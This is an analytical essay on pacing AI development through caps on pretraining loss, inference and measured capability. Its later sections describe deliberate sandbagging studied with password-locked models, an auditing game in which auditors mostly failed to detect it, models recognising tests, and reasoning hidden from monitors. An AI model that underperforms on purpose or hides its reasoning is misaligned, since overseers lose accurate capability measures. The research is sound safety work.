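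A partial defence of the rule is that a developer that starts from a better pretrained model can probably get further with the same later training. GPT-4.5 was a larger model that OpenAI released without the long reasoning training that o3 received. If that training had added the same 22 points to GPT-4.5, the result would have scored 159, well above o3, though gains may not add up so neatly. On this view, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 because of what OpenAI could have made from it, but it still would not have limited what OpenAI made from GPT-4o.

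Ivanov estimates how much growth a cap on loss would leave. The 19 models all use reasoning, came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with downloadable parameters improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would have continued if loss had not changed.

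Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies, but if it does, a cap on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Under a cap, post-training and inference compute would be the only ways left to improve a model, so companies would put more effort into them than they did in these 18 months, which would push the share above 52%. But post-training might run into limits that only a better pretrained model could remove. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then probably build even more capable ones without breaking the cap.

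Kaplan's post also contains evidence that loss is a better target than training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train and so would fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. Many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026), which is also the source for the 10²⁶ comparison. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

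### Making the loss worse on purpose

The second objection is that companies could easily evade the limit. A developer could adjust its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, and so assigns a probability of zero to every token containing one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text gives the model an infinite loss, which satisfies any limit. Such a model could surely still be extremely capable.

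An auditor would spot that at once, but a milder version is easy to build. Suppose a company adds a final step that takes 5% of the probability away from every prediction and spreads it over nonsense tokens. The loss rises by −ln 0.95, or 0.051, which equals about four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. When the model writes text for customers, the company can set the software to ignore very unlikely tokens, so nobody notices a difference.

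Auditors could catch this too. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the pretraining code and datasets, and train the model a little more to see whether its loss drops suddenly. The loss would drop because a few steps of ordinary training would remove the scattered 5%.

It is harder to decide what counts as cheating when a company has a legitimate reason for the change. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text. Either may be a sensible way to build a model but could worsen its score at predicting one token at a time. A company might also train on data that raises the loss in a way that extra training can't easily reverse. Where pretraining ends is also open to dispute. A developer could stop early, report the loss, then train the model on the rest of the text and call that post-training.

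In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. A loss comes from a fixed calculation on a fixed text, whereas a benchmark score depends on the instructions, the tools and whether the model performs to its full ability. A company therefore has fewer ways to manipulate a loss without auditors noticing, provided that they can see how it trained the model.

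### Can companies share one test?

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and their tokenizers differ. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim notes, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Under a single limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this would not be hard.

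The adjustment is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, about one letter in English. Adding up the loss over the whole text and dividing by the number of bytes gives the loss per byte:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

For example, suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code. Company A's tokenizer produces 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Company B's produces 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.70 per token. A's total loss is 250 × 0.80 = 200, or 0.200 per byte, and B's is 320 × 0.70 = 224, or 0.224 per byte. A's model is the better predictor, even though its loss per token is higher. Ivanov used a correction of this kind to compare 19 models from different families, so the conversion is feasible.

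Loss per byte still depends on the text used, so companies would also need a shared test set. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily, but keeping it out of training data would be difficult. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes quoting OpenAI's staff, records that they valued their internal codebase as a test because they knew nobody outside had it. A shared set would lose that advantage if every company received a copy. The third party could keep the text secret and run the companies' unreleased pretrained models itself, or write new tests regularly. Ivanov used only text that appeared after the training data cutoffs of all 19 models. A regulator that did the same would also have to run older models on each new text, because a harder text raises every model's loss.

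Even a secret test measured per byte would not be a fair comparison between companies whose training data differed. A company that trains mostly on code will predict code better than one that trains mostly on books, even if its model is less capable overall. This is why Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead. Ivanov found strong correlations between kinds of text, which suggests that the problem may be modest when a test covers many of them, although the correlations on individual datasets were sometimes weaker. Under a cap, a company could also deliberately leave material resembling the test out of pretraining and add it afterward.

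A simpler arrangement would avoid comparing companies. Kaplan reads Pachocki as suggesting that companies could use the measure individually, so each could set a limit on its own scale. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise says that how loss changes within one family of models matters most at first. Each company's limit could start from its current best model and a fixed test set. Rivals would then have to trust that the limits were equally strict, and a company behind the others would object to stopping before it caught up.

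### Is an incomplete limit worth having?

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a better set of rules. They support even this simple version if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki doesn't say who would judge it.

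They answer the main objections mostly on practical grounds. They expect people to notice flagrant cheating and improve the standard. They think the delay would be worthwhile even though companies could store up unused algorithmic progress, unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. The limit doesn't cover post-training, which they see as a reason to add further limits later rather than to reject this one. They treat the unknown floor and the detachment from practical tests as questions about when to apply a limit, and they think AI progress should slow down now anyway.

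Kaplan's third objection, which appeared two days after this verdict, challenges it more seriously. If a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which models attempt tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make models more dangerous at a given level of capability.

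The size of this effect is unknown. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning, so the harm depends on how much more of it they would do because of the limit. Developers can also work directly on fixing flawed environments. But Larsen and colleagues' claim that the limit can't be harmful just because it is incomplete holds only if the shift toward reinforcement learning is small, or if a rule on post-training follows soon.

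Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's wording allows for this, since the limits would also be based on other measurements. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, calls perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit in many pacing systems.

Both sides would still need a way to decide when developers may exceed a limit. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors might formally meet Pachocki's condition and still miss the behaviour that the next models learn to hide. If no milestone is convincing, companies will have to keep a limit they accepted as temporary, or exceed it without the assurance of safety it was meant to provide.

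## How much capability can be added after pretraining?

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss hardly changed. A developer that stopped pretraining today could still improve its models by doing more reinforcement learning, using more inference compute on each task, or adding tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is ordinary software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a job into steps and passing results between copies of the model. A cap on pretraining compute or loss would allow all three, so its effect depends on how much capability they can add.

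### Converting a gain into training compute

A five-point gain on a mathematics test may not be comparable to a five-point gain on a web-search test. To put such gains on a common scale, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score as much as a given technique does. Researchers test a model trained with compute C with and without the technique, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without it would need to match the score achieved with it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

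One of their cases is Toolformer, a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹, less than 0.1% as much. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as Toolformer's pretraining. The gain on these tests was larger than 20, because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it. But the tools brought no significant improvement on translation, so the gain there was about 1.

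Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, which may have favoured tests on which the new technique did well. A high figure can also mean that training compute is useless for the task. For example, a model can't learn today's date from any amount of pretraining, so access to a calendar would have an almost unlimited gain by this measure.

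Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same measure to reasoning models. It fits a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's older models to their pretraining compute, then uses it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two companies' models, the central estimate is about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

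Roughly half of the tenfold gain came from the training itself and half from letting the model think for longer. The two effects multiply, so each contributed a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of progress. A developer that stopped pretraining now could not get this gain again by teaching its models to reason, because today's models already do.

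### How far does reinforcement learning go?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance grows with this kind of training. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program can check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve as the reinforcement-learning compute, C, increased:

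R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, which the rate approaches with more training but can't pass. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 61%, and B is 2. It reaches 40.5% at C_mid, 52.8% with twice that compute, 58.6% with four times, and 60.4% with eight times, so the last doubling adds less than two points.

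The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and it predicted the second half closely.

Each ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one kind of problem. An early version of the recipe had a ceiling of 52%, and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it to 61%. Repeated runs of a single recipe varied by only about two points. Longer answers and larger batches (more attempts to learn from at each step) also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a much higher ceiling than the small one and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

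The result for Scout suggests that a freeze on pretraining would eventually slow reinforcement learning too, because the developer would have to keep using its current base model. But the developer could still raise that model's ceilings by improving the recipe, and some improvements, such as a change in numerical precision, would not count toward a limit on training compute. It could also add new kinds of tasks, each with its own curve.

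Developers also can't easily tell how close a ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the usual range of training almost perfectly, because most runs end before the curve starts to flatten. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute of the runs they were based on. They were less reliable in coding and planning.

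The gains also depend on how much more compute companies can add after pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek could have multiplied that by about 27 before it matched pretraining. Leading companies have since made some of that increase. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. OpenAI focused so much on post-training that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains.

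A regulator could catch training on this scale. If DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3.75% of that is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the limit MIRI's draft sets for further training of existing models. Toolformer's fine-tuning used one ten-thousandth of the compute that limit allows.

### Attempts, tokens and the price of an answer

One way to spend inference compute is to try a task many times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and 92% with fifty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model often fails the same task every time for the same reason. Krajewski and colleagues found on a set of programming problems that −log of the success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training compute. This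 suggests that better pretrained models gain more from repetition.

Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can pick out the correct answer. A hacker knows at once whether an attack worked, and a program can check a formal proof, but nobody can quickly tell which of fifty business plans is the best. In one case that Davidson and colleagues collected, a second model chose among 100 candidate answers to school mathematics problems. This let a model with 6 billion parameters outperform one with 175 billion. The compute-equivalent gain was at least 26, but inference took about 200 times as much compute.

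Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023, gives general estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. For most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could substitute for about a tenfold increase in training compute. For programming and formal proofs, where checking an answer takes little compute, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

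Those estimates predate reasoning models, but a recent one is close to them. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores of models with different amounts of training. To reach 70% on a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the other's performance. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so the true figure may be lower.

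Comparisons between different models mix the effect of tokens with the models' other differences. Running one model at several budgets is more informative. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested each of six models at the usual token budget and a larger one. They used the five benchmarks below, with five attempts per task in each test condition.

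| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
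| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software figures are low partly because the starting budgets were large. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. HealthBench performance, by contrast, barely improved even with 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

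Hacking ability responds most strongly to a larger token budget. For the best models, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, and AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on two simulated networks. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

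Other tests found much smaller gains from larger token budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the success rate grew much more slowly beyond about 150,000 tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million had minimal effect. But if success rises with the logarithm of the budget, a doubling should bring less than a quarter of the gain from AISI's twentyfold increase. The kind of work also matters. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success at offensive security tasks rose with spending, while on a benchmark of defensive investigations the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

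Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. Among hacking models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The same company's models could therefore comply with a rate cap when tested at the smaller budget and exceed it on the same tasks at the larger one.

### What tools and scaffolding add

Scaffolding works partly by using more inference compute. In 2023, a program that made GPT-3.5 plan, test its code and reconsider its mistakes raised its score above that of GPT-4 alone on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute-equivalent gain was above 10 and that the program used about 80 times as much inference compute as a single answer.

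Large token budgets are hardly usable without such software. The smallest model in the AISI tests could read only about 200,000 tokens at once, and a run of 10 million would have exceeded that limit many times over. McFadyen and colleagues had each model replace the earlier part of its record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This let the model continue but risked losing details.

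Other tools let a model do things that no language model can do alone. Researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and it planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated here, because a larger model without the equipment would still produce only text. Recent evaluations usually give every model a command line and a programming language from the start, so their results don't separate the tools' contribution from the model's.

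Developers can use several additions together, but Davidson and colleagues doubt that the gains multiply. For example, a calculator helps less once the model can write programs. Adding up separate estimates would therefore exaggerate the total gain.

### Can inference undo a limit on training?

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that growth in inference compute could undermine rules based on training compute. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that using ten times as much inference compute is worth increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. By that rule, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth about 630 times as much pretraining. With that much more inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, would perform like one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training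 run used.

Ruiloba Portilla, who did the later analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, concludes that training thresholds remain viable. Yet the exchange rate in that analysis is almost the same as Ord's. It takes 25 times as much inference to match ten times as much training, so each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training. They disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores stop rising beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training compute stay ahead at any token budget. Ord had named such plateaus as the main limitation but expected developers to push them back quickly.

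The evidence favours a middle position. Ruiloba Portilla's data come largely from question-and-answer tests, which leave limited room for extra work. In the AISI tests, all ten models were still improving at hacking tasks at the 50-million-token limit. Nobody has shown that a ten-thousandfold increase works across tasks in general, but a twentyfold increase clearly works for hacking, one of the capabilities a cap would most need to restrain.

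Defenders of training limits can reply that inference also runs on chips, so a regulator could meter it. But a single task uses far too little compute to reach any training threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a task of 50 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations. Ten million such tasks would equal a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

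A rule could instead limit the tokens spent on each task, but someone would have to decide where a task ends, because a user could stop at the limit, save the notes and start again in a new session. Ord makes the related objection that a rule counting inference would have to regulate how people use a dangerous object, whereas training thresholds regulate the object itself.

Metering a company's total inference is easier, and a cap on research compute already covers inference for internal work. Capping the total limits how many tasks can get a large inference budget. With 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Such a limit would slow a company that wanted to automate thousands of research projects, but it would do little to stop a single cyberattack.

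A company can also make temporary gains from inference last by running a model at great length on hard problems, keeping the best solutions, and training the next version to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, by repeatedly training to predict the results of its own long searches. Ruiloba Portilla cannot tell from public data whether AI companies have such a loop working, but finds that it is getting cheaper, with the cost of reaching a given score on one well-known set of benchmarks falling about 73-fold a year. A rule could cover part of this by counting the computing that produces training data, as the recitals of the EU AI Act do.

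### What would a cap have to fix?

A law that limits "the capability of a model" has no definite meaning unless it also specifies the test conditions. The most obvious condition is the token budget, since changing it alone can move a hacking horizon from 2 hours to 14. The law also needs to specify the tools, the software for handling long records, the number of answers a model may submit, and whether the model is told that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not.

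The law would also need to specify how much fine-tuning a model can undergo and still count as the same model. If it allowed none, a company could wait until after the test to run a final, low-compute stage of training. If it allowed any amount, the test would have to cover every model that someone could build from the original. A compute limit on fine-tuning would be a workable compromise, although Toolformer shows that 10¹⁹ FLOP can add a lot of capability.

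A fixed token budget would go out of date as models became able to use more tokens. AISI is developing minimum budgets, which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. A regulator could instead set the budget in money, say $1,000 a task, which is closer to what an attacker or a customer cares about. But as prices fell, $1,000 would buy more work, so a model that was legal at release could exceed the ceiling a year later without any change.

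While a developer runs the model on its own machines, it can hold back some of these gains from outsiders by limiting tokens, refusing fine-tuning, and monitoring what customers send and receive. Davidson and colleagues propose restricting features and how often people may use a model. These measures are imperfect because customers can spread work over several accounts and run tools on their own computers, where the developer sees only the text. The developer could also still use larger budgets internally. In 2023, Epoch AI already expected that the most capable, inference-heavy versions of a model might never be available at scale.

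Once others have a model's weights (its parameters), the developer can no longer restrict how they use or improve it. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of about $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning with 1% of that computing would cost $500,000. Teaching GPT-3 to use a web browser took about 0.01% of its training computing, and the same share for GPT-4 would cost $5,000. Many more people can afford these sums than can afford the original training.

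High inference costs offer some protection, because anyone who downloads or steals a model must pay to run it. Ord's original essay concluded that inference scaling would lower the importance of open weights; the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says "somewhat lower". The protection is weak against someone with only a few important tasks. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform 10²² operations in a week at full speed, enough for 1,000 tasks of 50 million tokens each on the model in the example above. Even at a tenth of that speed, they could complete 100 such tasks in a week.

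Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with restrictions starting below the dangerous level of capability. For a model whose weights will be public, the buffer has to cover any capability outsiders may add for as long as they use the model. If those additions were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, as early reasoning training was, a developer would have to stop at a tenth of the effective compute it thought safe.

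## How much capability can tests miss?

A safety buffer has to cover both what people add to a model after testing and abilities the model already had that the tests missed. Elicitation headroom is the gap between a model's measured performance and what the same model could do with better elicitation. If a model completes 40% of a set of tasks in a test and would complete 55% with better instructions, its headroom on those tasks is 15 percentage points. The second figure is unknown until someone finds the better instructions, so whoever sets a cap has to estimate it.

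### Why a score comes out too low

Evaluators sometimes miss capability because they phrase the task badly, allow too few tokens or make a mistake. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 3 September and corrected the HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. Outside testers have less control than the developer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes their trouble with Claude Fable 5, whose safety filter stopped some prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal, and if they counted it as a failure, the score measured the filter as well as the model.

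Tests may also miss an ability that instructions alone don't bring out but light fine-tuning does. The model may also underperform because its developer trained it to, or because of something it learned in training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare a developer that hides abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

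Under a cap on measured capability, a company benefits from all of these gaps and can exploit most of them without lying. It can skimp on elicitation, postpone some fine-tuning until after the test, or do nothing when it notices that its model is performing below its ability on some kind of task.

### What a few demonstrations bring back

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows how much is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure the hidden performance by supplying the password, and they then tried to recover it without the password.

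They mainly fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, which are good answers for it to imitate. For writing a program, solving a mathematics problem or explaining a mistake in code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, needed a few hundred, probably because a single-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full written solution.

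Demonstrations from one area often unlocked others too. Training on one category of mathematics problems restored performance in the rest, even when the researchers had locked each category with a different password. But demonstrations from a subject they hadn't locked helped little, so an evaluator can't count on unlocking a model with whatever examples are at hand.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, performance often stayed far below the level the model reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. This is a problem for tests of the most capable models, because if a model can do something that no person can, nobody can write a good demonstration of it.

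Evaluators who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, and can then use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. The process recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and criticising code. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that the locked model produced few correct solutions to learn from.

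These results show that fine-tuning can recover an ability that someone has recently hidden, but not how much ability tests miss in ordinary models. The lock was a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues had deliberately trained the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to recover than an ability nobody had trained. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later, though the amount was still small. The study also didn't test models whose developers had tried to make them resist fine-tuning, which a cap would give developers a reason to do.

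### Finding the models that hold back

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether one team could detect deliberate underperformance set up by another. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, used the same kind of password-locked model, which Hofstätter and colleagues had also studied earlier that year. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones.

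One underperformer, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. The red team tried to mislead the auditors by giving some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-argument. Yew, an honest model, was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger.

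The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was sandbagging, but its mistakes looked genuine because it had learned them from a model that really made them. Yew appeared to be sandbagging because it performed worse than its apparent size suggested.

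Prompting misled the team most. The team tried instructions that should not have helped an honest model, including Bible verses, and expected only a sandbagger to improve. Some honest models improved as much as the sandbaggers or more. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged the double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes.

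In the second round, the team had up to 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models, so it trained them on one correct demonstration per test. Cedar's scores rose above its password level, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team still got only two of the five right. It had no time to set up this training for the hacking tasks, and it became less suspicious of Oak. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points.

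Fine-tuning was better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too. One honest model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. An auditor can't tell such a gain from that of a model that had been sandbagging slightly.

The law could apply the cap to a model's score after fine-tuning on one demonstration, whatever the reason for the improvement. The regulator would then not have to prove that anyone had hidden anything. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks to remove possible sandbagging, which they found easier than detecting it.

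However, the score after fine-tuning can be too high. Nearly every model reached almost 100% at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model only had to repeat the winning game. Oak's 35-point gain is also much larger than the 13 points it gained from the password, so part of the larger gain may come from what the model learned from the demonstration. Evaluators can reduce this problem by changing the tasks between training and testing, and by giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability.

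The study is most informative about a company that deliberately cheats, since the red team did what such a company would do. It is less informative about a model that starts holding back by itself. Such a model might reveal its plan in its written reasoning and be easier to catch, or it might resist the training. We can't estimate from the results how often auditors would succeed, because the tests all had clear right answers and a single blue team examined only ten models, including five from an easier practice game. In the practice game, where the honest models had no odd habits, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and didn't mistake any honest model for one.

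### Abilities that have not appeared yet

Fine-tuning can also give early warning of an ability that today's models lack, where forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way around this. They describe a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score rises once the ability appears. E is the loss at which it appears. A model with a loss above E scores no better than chance.

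Fine-tuning on the task raises E, the loss at which the ability appears, so weaker models show it too. More fine-tuning data raises E further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the change in E. They then extrapolated the curve to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which future models will show the ability without fine-tuning.

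They made their predictions from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at chance on the four benchmarks, and checked those predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The last column converts the lead in compute into time, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Equivalent notice |
|---|---|---|
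| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Ten months' notice would help a regulator, but it may be hard to get for frontier models. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss. According to the scaling formula fitted to Chinchilla, lowering that model's loss by 0.1 would take more than 100 times its training compute, so a prediction could pass this test and still be wrong by years. Most of the study's errors were much smaller than 0.1. The method also depends on fine-tuning for one task at a time, which may work less well for long projects that combine many skills.

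In a harder case, they predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because their largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up its formation. This matters less for a cap than it might seem, because if a few hundred examples give a model a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get that ability either way. Evaluators would find it with a test that includes light fine-tuning, but the model would score no better than chance on a test that relies on prompting.

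### Do models score differently when they recognise a test?

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

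These counts are too low if models notice a test without writing it down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, both for this reason and because testers often see only part of the reasoning. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate may be higher.

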